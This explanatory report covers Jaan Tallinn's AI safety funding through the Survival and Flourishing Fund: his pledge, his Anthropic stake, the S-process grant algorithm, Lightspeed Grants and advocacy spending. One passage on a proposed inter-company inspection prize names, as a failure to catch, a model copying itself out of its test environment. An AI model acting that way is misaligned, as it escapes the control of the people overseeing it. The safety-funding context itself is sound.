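# Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of AI safety

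## Jaan Tallinn's money, pledge and stated priorities

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing very large-scale harm, including human extinction. Much of it happens at small nonprofits that depend on donations, and a few donors supply most of the money. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, is one of the largest of these donors. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where outside evaluators and an allocation algorithm help decide how much each applicant gets.

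Tallinn made his first fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, the internet telephone service that eBay bought in 2005. Around 2009 he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably kill them unless its builders first solved some hard technical problems. Tallinn began giving money to the cause and later co-founded two organisations concerned with such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. Kahn's *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) described him as arguably the technology investor who had done the most about the threat, though he was far less famous than Elon Musk.

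Much of the money goes to the United States. Tallinn attributes this to the available options and to history. He says that when he took up AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco, with a few more at Oxford, and he found his collaborators among them.

The field's biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Public data on its share of the field's funding are poor. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-made reference site, it has given $336 million to AI safety since 2014, about 60% of the field's external funding, and Tallinn has given more than $150 million to all causes in his lifetime. At face value, that leaves roughly $224 million from all other outside donors, and Tallinn probably accounts for more than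 half of it. If these rough figures are right, an organisation that Coefficient Giving turns down has lost its chance at more than half of the field's outside money. The gap between the two funders can be much smaller in a single year. The same site puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $50 million, close to what Tallinn gave to all causes that year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grew out of grant-making that Tallinn used to fund through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch had co-founded. BERI decided to hand this grant-making over to separate teams, and Critch oversaw the change. SFF dates its start to 2019, when BERI gave it about $2 million, so its first money came indirectly from Tallinn. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-process, its method for turning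 several evaluators' judgements into one set of grants.

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" and has no endowment. It collects and evaluates applications, then advises its Funders on where to donate. The Funders are the donors who supply the money for each round, and they have the final say over it. For most of SFF's history, Tallinn has been the main Funder. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), builds the software, runs the operations and pays out some of the grants.

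### The pledge and the yearly totals

In 2020 Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a page of philanthropic policies and a concrete commitment for the years 2020 to 2024. The formula is short:

commitment for the year = 20,000 × the lowest price of one ether during that year

Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, is the second-largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin. Tallinn measured the result in "endpoint grants", meaning money that reaches the organisations doing the work rather than sitting with an intermediary.

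In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so the commitment, 20,000 times that price, was $42 million. Tallinn's donations funded $51 million of endpoint grants that year, 21% more than the commitment, and another $2.0 million went on administration and philanthropic software. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reported $22 million against a commitment of $14.4 million, based on a lowest price of $718.11. Of that $22 million, $1.9 million went to organisations that make their own grants and perhaps should not be counted, but the total easily exceeded the commitment without it.

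The pledge is cautious because it uses the year's lowest ether price, so a single bad day can set the minimum for all twelve months. It is also hard to plan around, since the minimum can only fall during the year and nobody knows its final level until the end of December. The minimum can vary widely between years, and it nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024 under the same terms. Tallinn gave well above it in both years, so the formula served as a public minimum and probably had little effect on how much he gave. His giving was also limited by the capacity to give money away. In the 2021 overview, Tallinn mentioned a large charitable project still in progress that was not included in the reported numbers, and remarked that SFF's process alone could not handle such an amount if ether held its price.

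The public totals come in two kinds, those for SFF's rounds and those for everything Tallinn gave.

| Year | What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tallinn's endpoint grants, all channels | $22 million |
| 2022 | SFF recommendations | $16 million |
| 2024 | SFF recommendations | $41 million |
| 2024 | Tallinn's endpoint grants, all channels | $51 million |
| 2025 | SFF recommendations | $34.3 million |
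| 2026 | SFF Main Round only, two Funders | $63.6 million |

Subtracting one kind of figure from the other is unreliable because SFF often pays a round's grants in the following calendar year. Based on the 2024 rows, about a fifth of the giving seems to have happened outside SFF, but Tallinn himself estimates that about half of it does not appear in SFF's public list.

The 2026 figure must also be split, because Moskovitz joined that round as a second Funder. Tallinn's share of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists for the round adds up to about $34 million. About $9 million of this is in Matching Pledges, which Tallinn pays only as grantees raise money from other donors. With those pledges included, Tallinn's share alone exceeded SFF's advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million for the whole round.

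The pledge ran out at the end of 2024, and the yearly overviews on it cover 2020 to 2024. Tallinn said his philanthropy would continue. By April 2025 he had made more than $4 million in endpoint grants for that year and had promised at least $10 million to the 2025 SFF round. The round's final amount was more than three times that minimum and is the closest thing to a public total for 2025.

About 86% of the 2025 round, or $29.4 million across 89 organisations, went to AI. Biosecurity, the prevention of engineered or natural pandemics, received about $2.6 million, and other global catastrophic risks only about $160,000. The remaining $2.1 million went to causes including longevity, fertility, forecasting and mathematics. Some grantees work on more than one cause, so the AI share could be as low as 82% or as high as 89%, depending on how they are classified.

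### What Tallinn wants the money to do

Tallinn's priorities reach the grants indirectly. They guide the evaluators, who remain free to support work outside them and sometimes do.

In the early years of the pledge the concern was existential risk in general. The Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), a podcast episode, takes in synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns" alongside AI. SFF's grants had a similar spread, with more for nuclear risk and for general resilience to catastrophe than in later rounds, although AI already took the largest share. By 2025 Tallinn's published priorities included a set of specific measures for restricting AI:

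- Liability laws would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which gives them a financial reason to be careful before release.
- Labelling requirements would oblige companies to give the public information about AI products, much as food producers must list ingredients.
- Veto committees would have the power to block a dangerous step, such as a planned training run, before a company takes it.
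- Data-centre certification would allow large computing sites to operate only if they met set conditions, and would tell authorities where large-scale training can happen.
- Speed limits would cap the pace of AI development, most simply by capping the computing power that developers may use.
- A global off-switch would let authorities shut AI systems down worldwide in an emergency.

The speed limit and the off-switch both depend on certification. Nobody can enforce a speed limit on computers whose location they don't know, and an off-switch that misses a few large data centres is of little use. Liability and labelling don't need certification and fit into existing law, but a company can comply with both and keep building more powerful systems.

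Critics have told Tallinn that the list is too soft. They expect AI companies to find loopholes in the complicated schemes, and they doubt that veto committees would work because supposedly independent boards at AI companies have repeatedly failed to restrain them. Some would rather see grants go to coalitions that fight particular data centres, where local residents and environmental groups already have a stake. Tallinn thanked the critics, agreed that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and passed their criticism to the people drafting one. The objection to veto committees seems the hardest to answer, since a committee is only as effective as the law that makes its refusals binding. The case against certification is weaker because, although certification is slow and technical, every stricter proposal for limiting AI training needs something like it.

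Tallinn again provided guidance for the evaluators in 2026, and the rounds were designed to cover a wider range of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across six budgets. The largest, $10 million to $20 million, was for the general Main Track. A Freedom Track, with $2 million to $4 million, was for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority in governments, corporations or elsewhere. A Fairness Track with the same budget was for uses of AI that help people who have little power now.

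The other three budgets, also $2 million to $4 million each and all from Tallinn, were for separate rounds on themes that SFF's process had seldom supported. One is climate change. SFF's organisers call AI's present effect on the environment tiny globally but think much larger effects, good or bad, are plausible within decades. Another is animal welfare, partly on the argument that how people treat animals today may shape how AI systems later treat all sentient life. The last is human self-enhancement, including research into raising human intelligence, which the organisers see as a way for people to keep pace with machines. Together the theme rounds made up 30% of the planned money, whereas about a seventh of the 2025 money went to areas other than AI, though the organisers tie all three themes partly to AI as well.

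Tallinn has also committed money to a prize that is closer to the list of restrictions. SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to whoever gets frontier AI companies to inspect one another under independent supervision. The companies would inspect each model before its release for security failures, such as leaks from the laboratory or the model copying itself out of its test environment. Tallinn has promised $5 million outright, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million.

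### The Anthropic stake

Most of Tallinn's wealth now comes from his stake in Anthropic, which builds the AI technology he fears. He invested an estimated $60 million in the company in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Forbes valued his holding at $18.3 billion at that day's close, roughly 300 times his investment. An older estimate on the Longterm Wiki puts his entire fortune at about $900 million. One percent of the Anthropic stake would be $183 million, more than five times the 2025 SFF round.

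People often ask Tallinn why someone so worried about AI would invest in it. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He says that a concerned shareholder has a voice inside the company. He also argues that prominent AI founders raise money easily, so if he had stayed out, investors who do not care about the danger would have bought the shares. Finally, he treats the shares as a kind of hedge, because they would be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work would need more money.

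The main objection is that such investment speeds up the race between AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz both backed Anthropic's first large funding round. Critics argue that without them the company would have had a harder start, and that people in AI safety might have withheld their support from yet another competitor. Tallinn answers that the founders would have raised an equivalent sum anyway, perhaps on better terms, but didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part. He concedes that citing "aligned" investors may have helped with early recruiting.

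The defence looks weakest here. If the money was replaceable, Tallinn's investment did not speed anything up. But the argument about a voice inside the company only holds if it matters who the shareholders are. If their identity affects how Anthropic behaves, it could also have affected researchers' decisions about whether to work there, and skilled staff are harder to replace than capital.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had the same opportunity and declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn says the signal made him hesitate too, and that he discussed the question at around that time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts that the criticism is fair if one judges a policy for everyone in his position rather than a single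 purchase, since a whole class of investors abstaining might change something even if one investor abstaining may not. Still, it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

Critics also worry that an investor will find it harder to criticize the company in public. Tallinn's conduct so far gives that worry little support. Within weeks of the listing, he called for a halt to AI training, as Dina reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026), and said the US government had taken a step in the right direction by stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's own most advanced models.

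The listing that made Tallinn's stake valuable also brought Anthropic more than $80 billion in new capital, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine quotes in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). That is over a thousand times SFF's 2026 Main Round. If Tallinn's account of the early funding is right, his investment led to only a small part of that capital, but his proceeds would have to do a great deal of good per dollar to offset even that part.

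The money also has to arrive in time. Before the listing, Tallinn called illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy and conceded that the policy works badly if powerful AI comes very soon, because he might not be able to sell first. Public trading eases that problem, although early shareholders commonly have to wait some months before they can sell. In 2025 someone asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away his fortune in the time he expected to have left, and he said he did not. He said his timelines were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

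## How the S-process and Lightspeed Grants decide who gets money

Tallinn leaves much of the decision about what to fund to other people. SFF calls its evaluators Recommenders, and had six in a 2023 round and twelve in each of the 2024 and 2025 rounds. The S in S-process stands for "simulation". The software shows everyone where the money would go under the current inputs, so they can debate and change the result before any money moves.

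### From application to payment

Applicants to the 2026 Main Round had to file a form by 22 April. The form was also a request for a Speculation Grant, a fast grant that one trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve alone. There are about forty Speculators, each with a separate budget, according to *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), an applicant's account of the process. They had until 6 May to approve requests for that round, and most organisations get the money within a month of approval.

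The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a place in the round only to applicants who have a Speculation Grant. A Recommender can let in an application without one, but this is rare. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. That figure leaves out applicants who never reached evaluation, so it is not a success rate.

If the round later recommends more than the Speculation Grant, the applicant receives the difference, and if it recommends less, the applicant keeps the Speculation Grant and gets nothing further. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, had $433,911 in Speculation Grants when the round recommended $289,000. SFF tops up Speculators' budgets based on what the round recommends. That gives them a reason to guess what the Recommenders will like, although they don't know who the Recommenders will be.

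Recommenders have to skim every application that has a ticket. For those they take seriously, they draw a marginal value function, a curve stating how valuable the next dollar would be, given what the applicant has already received. In 2021 the software gave them three controls: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and how much the curve bends in between. The default was a straight line:

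value of the next dollar = v × (1 − x / m)

Here v is the value of the first dollar, x is what the applicant has received so far in the simulation, and m is the amount beyond which more money is useless.

The algorithm then takes the Recommenders in turn, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described it, and uses each one's curves to decide where that person's next bit of money goes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a Recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, puts each step at $1,000 in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. This continues until every Recommender's budget is spent. The Funder sets those budgets with another set of curves, which express how much to defer to each Recommender.

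The Recommenders then hold discussions, which in 2024 took three or four meetings of three hours each. They pick topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like, and the software helps by highlighting disagreements. Between meetings they read, interview applicants and revise their curves, which changes the simulated grants. The inputs lock at the end of the last meeting.

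The Funder can still adjust the amounts after that and make grants that the Recommenders did not endorse. Before one of the 2023 rounds had finished, Tallinn gave $1 million to physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Recommenders' figure for the group was $223,000, but the grant stayed at $1 million. Tegmark and Tallinn are co-founders of the Future of Life Institute.

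A full round takes six to eight months.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

An invented example shows the effect of taking turns. Two Recommenders, A and B, each have $100,000 to allocate in steps of $50,000. The table gives the value each Recommender sees in giving an applicant a first and a second $50,000.

| Applicant | A's values | B's values | Average | Grant by turns | Grant by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
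| X | 10, then 6 | 3, then 2 | 6.5, then 4 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Y | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | 4.5, then 3.5 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Z | 0, then 0 | 9, then 7 | 4.5, then 3.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

A goes first and gives $50,000 to X, a grant A values at 10. B gives $50,000 to Z, a grant B values at 9. On the second turn, A values another $50,000 for X at 6 and a first $50,000 for Y at 5, so A chooses X again. B also chooses Z again, at a value of 7. All the money has now been allocated, and Y gets nothing, although it is the only applicant that both rate at 4 or more. Z gets $100,000 even though A considers it worthless. SFF's real procedure differs mainly in its smaller steps and unequal budgets.

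A good reason not to average is that recommenders have no common unit of value, so a 9 from B may mean something quite different from a 9 from A. If B multiplied every number by ten, B's preferences would decide nearly everything under averaging. The grants would stay the same if recommenders took turns allocating money, because B's ranking alone determines where B's money goes.

The weakness is that a strong objection counts no more than indifference. Suppose A thinks Z is harmful and wants to enter −10 for both steps. Averaging would then give Z nothing, and X and Y $100,000 each. When Recommenders take turns, Z still gets its $100,000 from B. Mowshowitz raised this problem after the 2021 round and proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers that the others could see. Philosophers call this worry the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group does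 whatever its most optimistic member favours, and that member may have misjudged.

SFF says openly that its system generally favours applicants that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who object can publicly disendorse a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk, but the applicant still gets the money. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a fertility start-up, received a recommendation of $667,000 with two or more disendorsements. In 2021 any one Recommender could keep a grant off the public list, but could not stop it. The Recommenders unanimously gave up that power, partly because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to approve of every grant on the list.

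Since 2024 SFF has also brought back a little averaging through a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated extra Recommender whose curves are the equal-weighted average of everyone else's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in the main 2024 round and $3.58 million of $34.33 million in 2025, or about a tenth each time. It helps applicants like Y. For example, FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 in 2025 from the synthetic mean, more than from all twelve human Recommenders together.

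### Who the Recommenders are

The Main Track has six Recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, which SFF introduced in 2024, have three each. Applicants can flag an application for either specialised track, but any Recommender can fund any eligible applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) list the Recommenders who agreed to be named.

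| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Freedom | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Fairness | Irene Solaiman | Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár |
| Anonymous | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

For 2026, Liron Shapira, a Main Track Recommender, made his role public while applications were open and encouraged people to apply.

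The tracks were poor guides to where the money went. In 2025 SFF expected the Freedom Track to distribute $2 million to $4 million. Its three Recommenders directed $13.99 million, 41% of the round, while applications flagged for freedom alone received only $1.11 million. Freedom Recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. In 2021 the Recommender with the most influence directed only about twice as much as the one with the least. Since the Funder's curves determine how much each Recommender can place, the larger gap in 2025 probably reflects whom Tallinn trusted most. Recommenders can choose grantees without Tallinn's agreement, but he has a great deal of control over how much money each of them directs.

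The 2026 theme rounds separate the judges more strictly. Each has its own Recommenders with relevant expertise, who see only that round's applications, and SFF evaluates a proposal in only one round. A Speculator can move an application to a theme where it seems to have a better chance. SFF also ran a narrow round in 2024, with $4.1 million in expected grants, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are features built into AI chips that could enforce rules on their use.

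The Initiative Committee makes grants on its own initiative, without taking applications. SFF introduced it in 2024, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its members are Tallinn, SFF's advisors and two to five anonymous voters, according to SFF's description on the Longterm Wiki. The committee can reach people who would never apply, but outsiders know less about it than about an ordinary round because it has no open call and some of its voters are anonymous.

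### Time, incentives and a small social world

Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round is mostly favourable to the people involved. He thought the other Recommenders took the work seriously and argued honestly, and he directed his criticism at the conditions they worked under.

One problem was lack of time. None of the Recommenders worked on the round full-time. They investigated only some applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each, and relied on existing impressions of the rest. Some six- and seven-figure grants were made after very little research. Time was also short in 2024, when twelve hours of meetings allowed about nine minutes for each of the 80 or so applicants that got money, even if none was spent on those that didn't. Approval voting helps by directing that time to cases where discussion might matter, but it also lets many grants through with hardly any discussion.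 Mowshowitz suggested hiring staff to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders start.

The curves also give applicants a reason to ask for more. Under the straight-line formula, if a Recommender's money runs out when the next dollar is worth half of v, an applicant who can use $200,000 gets $100,000. To get the full $200,000, it would have to convince the Recommender that it could use $400,000. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they clearly did not correct enough. Organisations that win the larger sum feel pressure to spend it, since a record of spending helps them raise more.

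Recommenders also have an incentive to understate their enthusiasm. If two of them want to fund the same organisation, the one who ranks it higher tends to pay, which leaves the other with money for personal favourites. Mowshowitz believed that everyone resisted this temptation, so the process depends partly on recommenders' restraint.

The advantage that insiders have may be the hardest problem to fix with software. In 2021 most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, but most of the Recommenders thought in its terms, and applicants whom somebody already knew and trusted needed much less investigation. Insiders were also more likely to know that the fund existed and how to apply. Mowshowitz therefore advised applicants to associate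 with insiders, but not so closely that a friendly Recommender would have to recuse themselves.

Money was unusually plentiful in 2021. Any one Recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it, and an applicant mostly had to persuade one person that its work was better than nothing. By 2025, money was scarce. SFF published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommended grants for other donors to make beyond the level that Tallinn had funded. Applicants now have to compete harder, so thin research does more harm than it did in 2021.

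*SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by another Main Track Recommender, is harsher. The author likes the basic idea but calls the application exceptionally long and thinks it puts off promising projects. The process runs once a year, decisions come five months after the deadline, and, in the author's view, the Recommenders pay too little attention to how soon an applicant will run out of money. The author also predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track Recommenders would report a negative experience overall. The applicant in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* had a better experience. A Main Track Recommender read the draft before the deadline and found it too abstract, and the applicant rewrote it. Such feedback is useful, but it goes to applicants who know they can ask for it.

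SFF has made some changes that bear on these complaints. Speculation Grants provide money for part of the wait, and the 2026 form automatically includes a request for one. For the 2021 round, Tallinn picked new and returning Recommenders with a mix of views, and left part of the selection to chance. The specialised tracks and theme rounds bring in people from further away. None of these changes gives Recommenders more time, and SFF openly accepts that limit. It requires them to skim each eligible application, not evaluate it completely.

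### When Recommenders work for applicants

In a field this small, good judges often work for organisations that need money. The 2021 rules required Recommenders to declare their conflicts of interest at the start, and the group voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund the applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from decisions about Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, was a Recommender in the same round.

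The 2025 round was a harder test of the approach because Bourgon and Soares, who both sat on the Main Track, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. MIRI's recommendation rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1,607,000, most of it as a Matching Pledge. Main Track Recommenders contributed $46,000 of the total and Freedom Track Recommenders $1,561,000. This is what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares recused themselves and at least one person on another track was enthusiastic about MIRI. Recommenders in 2024 held their discussions within their own tracks, and if that was still so in 2025, neither man took part in the Freedom Track's discussions.

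In 2024 Balsa, a policy nonprofit that Mowshowitz founded, received $33,000, all from the Freedom Track, where he was one of three Recommenders. Under the 2021 rule, the money must have come from the other two, one of whom was anonymous.

The rule prevents the most obvious kind of self-dealing, but Recommenders who have spent weeks debating with a colleague may still think well of that colleague's organisation. Outsiders also can't check the conflicts of interest of anonymous Recommenders, who made up half of the 2024 group.

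### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone launched Lightspeed Grants in mid-2023, with Tallinn as the main Funder and a planned budget of $5 million. It promised faster decisions and was also meant to reduce reliance on a single funding mechanism. Habryka wanted different ways of giving out money to compete with one another.

Lightspeed ran alongside SFF's second round of 2023, with a separate group of Recommenders. It recommended $9.62 million, nearly double the planned amount, and Tallinn asked SFF to include the sum in its announcement. SFF's Recommenders recommended another $9.16 million. The remaining $2.51 million of the $21.29 million total was Tallinn's grant to MIT and Speculation Grants, beyond what the Recommenders had chosen.

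Lightspeed and SFF spent similar sums, but Lightspeed made 95 grants with a median of about $55,000, while SFF made 34 with a median of about $187,000. Many of Lightspeed's grants funded a single researcher's project, and the smallest were $1,000. SFF's grants went almost entirely to organisations. Lightspeed therefore reached applicants whom SFF's round largely missed, which is the best evidence that a second mechanism added something.

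Lightspeed's competition with SFF was limited, though, because Tallinn was the largest Funder of both and their applicants overlapped. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF factored them into its own round to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. Applicants gained a second set of judges who might support them, but those whom Tallinn's money would not reach had no new donor to turn to.

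SFF's announcements for 2024 and 2025 include no second Lightspeed round. The cost of evaluating applications may be part of the reason, since someone has to read a $1,000 request as well as a $500,000 one. Lightcone has since built a successor, Lightcone Commons, which charges funders for that work. They pay 5% on top of their grants, 2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform. At those rates, Lightspeed's $9.62 million would have brought in about $480,000.

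Lightcone Commons has completed its first round, and any funder can join without committing in advance. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied. It also changes what happens when two funders want to support the same project. They split the cost in proportion to what each is giving that round, so each has less to gain by waiting for the other to pay.

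## Funding for advocacy and policy work

Governments would have to adopt most of the restrictions Tallinn wants, such as liability laws and certified data centres. A donor who wants them has to fund advocacy as well as research, and US tax law makes advocacy harder to fund.

### Why lobbying is hard to fund

A 501(c)(3) charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying, which means trying to influence specific legislation. Most charities can choose to have their limit set by a fixed scale: 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a maximum of $1 million in total. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, and at most a quarter of that can go toward urging the public to contact legislators. Charities may not support candidates.

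These limits allow more policy work than they appear to. Briefing a regulator, publishing a balanced analysis of a bill, and warning the public that AI is dangerous do not count as lobbying. A charity that receives a general-support grant may also lobby within its own limit, and nearly every entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table is for general support.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. For a US donor in the top tax bracket, a $1 million gift to a charity costs about $650,000 after the deduction, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million. Tallinn lives in Estonia and probably loses less from this than an American donor would. Money already in a donor-advised fund is harder to direct to a 501(c)(4), because the charities that host these funds commonly refuse to make such grants. SFF keeps a donor-advised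 fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which legally owns the money and takes advice on where to send it.

Advocacy also exposes donors and grantees to attack, a risk that donors to technical research rarely face. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding information about their funding. Two of them, Encode and the Midas Project, had received SFF grants.

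### Paying through SFC

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and one of SFF's early Speculators, reported that the rules for his grants at the time excluded political advocacy groups.

By late 2023 the practice had changed. In its second round that year, SFF recommended $420,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed it. The Action Fund received $1.621 million in SFF's main round that year, more than any other applicant. Main Track Recommenders directed $1.508 million of this, so the grant did not depend on a single recommender on a specialised track. Speculators had already approved $1.12 million of it before the round ended, through the kind of grant that Aaronson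 had described as closed to political groups.

SFF originally listed Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) as the source of the $1.621 million, but its grant table now names Tallinn. Both can be right if Tallinn supplied the money and SFC paid it out. The Action Fund's tax status is the most likely reason for paying through SFC. As a company, SFC can pay recipients that a charitable account could pay only with difficulty or not at all.

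According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, SFC handles the Initiative Committee's grants and occasionally others. The committee's 2024 grants went to a wide range of recipients. They included another $1 million for the Action Fund, $1.2 million for an AI safety project at HitRecord, a media company, and $500,000 for Saturn Data, which makes prototypes of chips with built-in controls. They also included an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 to Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender that year. This flexibility comes with less outside scrutiny, because no host charity has to satisfy itself that each payment serves a charitable purpose.

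### How much goes to advocacy

Any estimate depends on what counts as advocacy, which here means work that aims directly to change what legislators, courts, companies or the public do about AI and other catastrophic risks. The table below assigns each grant in full to a single row by the grantee's main activity, and counts Matching Pledges in full. Policy research has its own row, and the table leaves out technical research and training programmes. Amounts are in millions of dollars, rounded, and include Moskovitz's part of the 2026 round.

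| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and legislation | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Public campaigns | under 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Journalism and communication | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Litigation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| **All advocacy** | **6.4** | **5.8** | **4.9** |
| Advocacy as a share of all grants | 16% | 17% | 8% |
| Policy research | 7.8 | 9.4 | 11.6 |

Over the three years, advocacy received about $17 million, or 12% of the money. Three organisations are hard to classify. Palisade Research runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour partly to alarm policymakers, the AI Futures Project writes widely read forecasts, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now campaigns for an international halt. Counting all three as advocacy would raise the share to 19%, and adding the rest of the policy research would raise it to about a third.

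The largest lobbying grant of 2025, $1.635 million, went to the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and takes the results to lawmakers. The money is subject to the limits on charitable lobbying because it went through the Hack Foundation, a charity. Encode, a youth-founded group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Action Fund, received $516,000. The Action Fund received $772,000, and the Secure AI Project, which works on state bills, received $383,000.

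None of these four groups appears in the 2026 round, which explains most of the fall in lobbying money. The only lobbying grant in that round is $532,000 to Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group. The Recommenders may have lost interest in American lobbying, or the groups may have found money elsewhere and not applied. The table also lists Initiative Committee grants for 2024 only, so later grants through SFC could be missing. In the main rounds alone, which exclude that committee's grants, advocacy's share still fell from 18% in 2024 to 8% in 2026.

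Funding for campaigning and litigation also grew. PauseAI Global, which organises protests and volunteers in support of an international pause, received $1.017 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz in 2026. Tallinn gave another $38,000 to its German branch. Funding for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology rose from $150,000 in 2025 to $1.012 million in 2026, and funding for its European counterpart, the Legal Safety Lab, rose from $101,000 to $771,000. One advantage of lawsuits for donors is that charities can bring them without using up their lobbying allowance.

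The main recipient in journalism is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and pays reporters. Tallinn's $807,000 grant in 2026 brought its three-year total to $2.1 million. Journalism is awkward to fund as advocacy because its value depends on reporters being free to write things their donors dislike.

The policy research row includes two organisations on the American right. The Foundation for American Innovation received $2.3 million over the three years. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank concerned with marriage and children, received $295,000 from Tallinn in 2026. The second grant is small, but it pays for access to an audience that AI safety groups have trouble reaching.

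### What Coefficient Giving funds and avoids

Coefficient Giving has spent far more than SFF on policy, mostly to build expertise. In 2019, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it gave Georgetown University $55 million to start a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also backed the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Such funding can influence legislation without the donor asking for a particular law. It drew criticism in 2023, when Politico reported on the fellows' ties to a single billionaire's philanthropy.

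In a fundraising appeal at the end of 2024, Oliver Habryka of the nonprofit Lightcone wrote that Moskovitz's foundation no longer wanted to support several kinds of work, including the community around Lightcone's site LessWrong and Republican-leaning think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation. Lightcone had lost the foundation's funding, so Habryka was not a neutral source, but the account was specific enough to compare with later grants.

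By 2026, Moskovitz was funding work outside those limits. Through SFF, he gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation and $3.0 million to Lightcone, as well as the money for PauseAI Global. These grants show that Coefficient Giving's main donor is now willing to be publicly associated with these groups, but not that its own staff would fund them, because SFF's Recommenders help determine the grants.

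Tallinn still leans more towards advocacy than Moskovitz does. By the sorting rule above, advocacy received about 10% of Tallinn's part of the 2026 round and about 5% of Moskovitz's. SFF's table lists only Tallinn as a funder of Tarbell and the Institute for Family Studies, but Moskovitz may also fund them through Coefficient Giving, which can support groups directly.

### Tallinn's own calls for a pause

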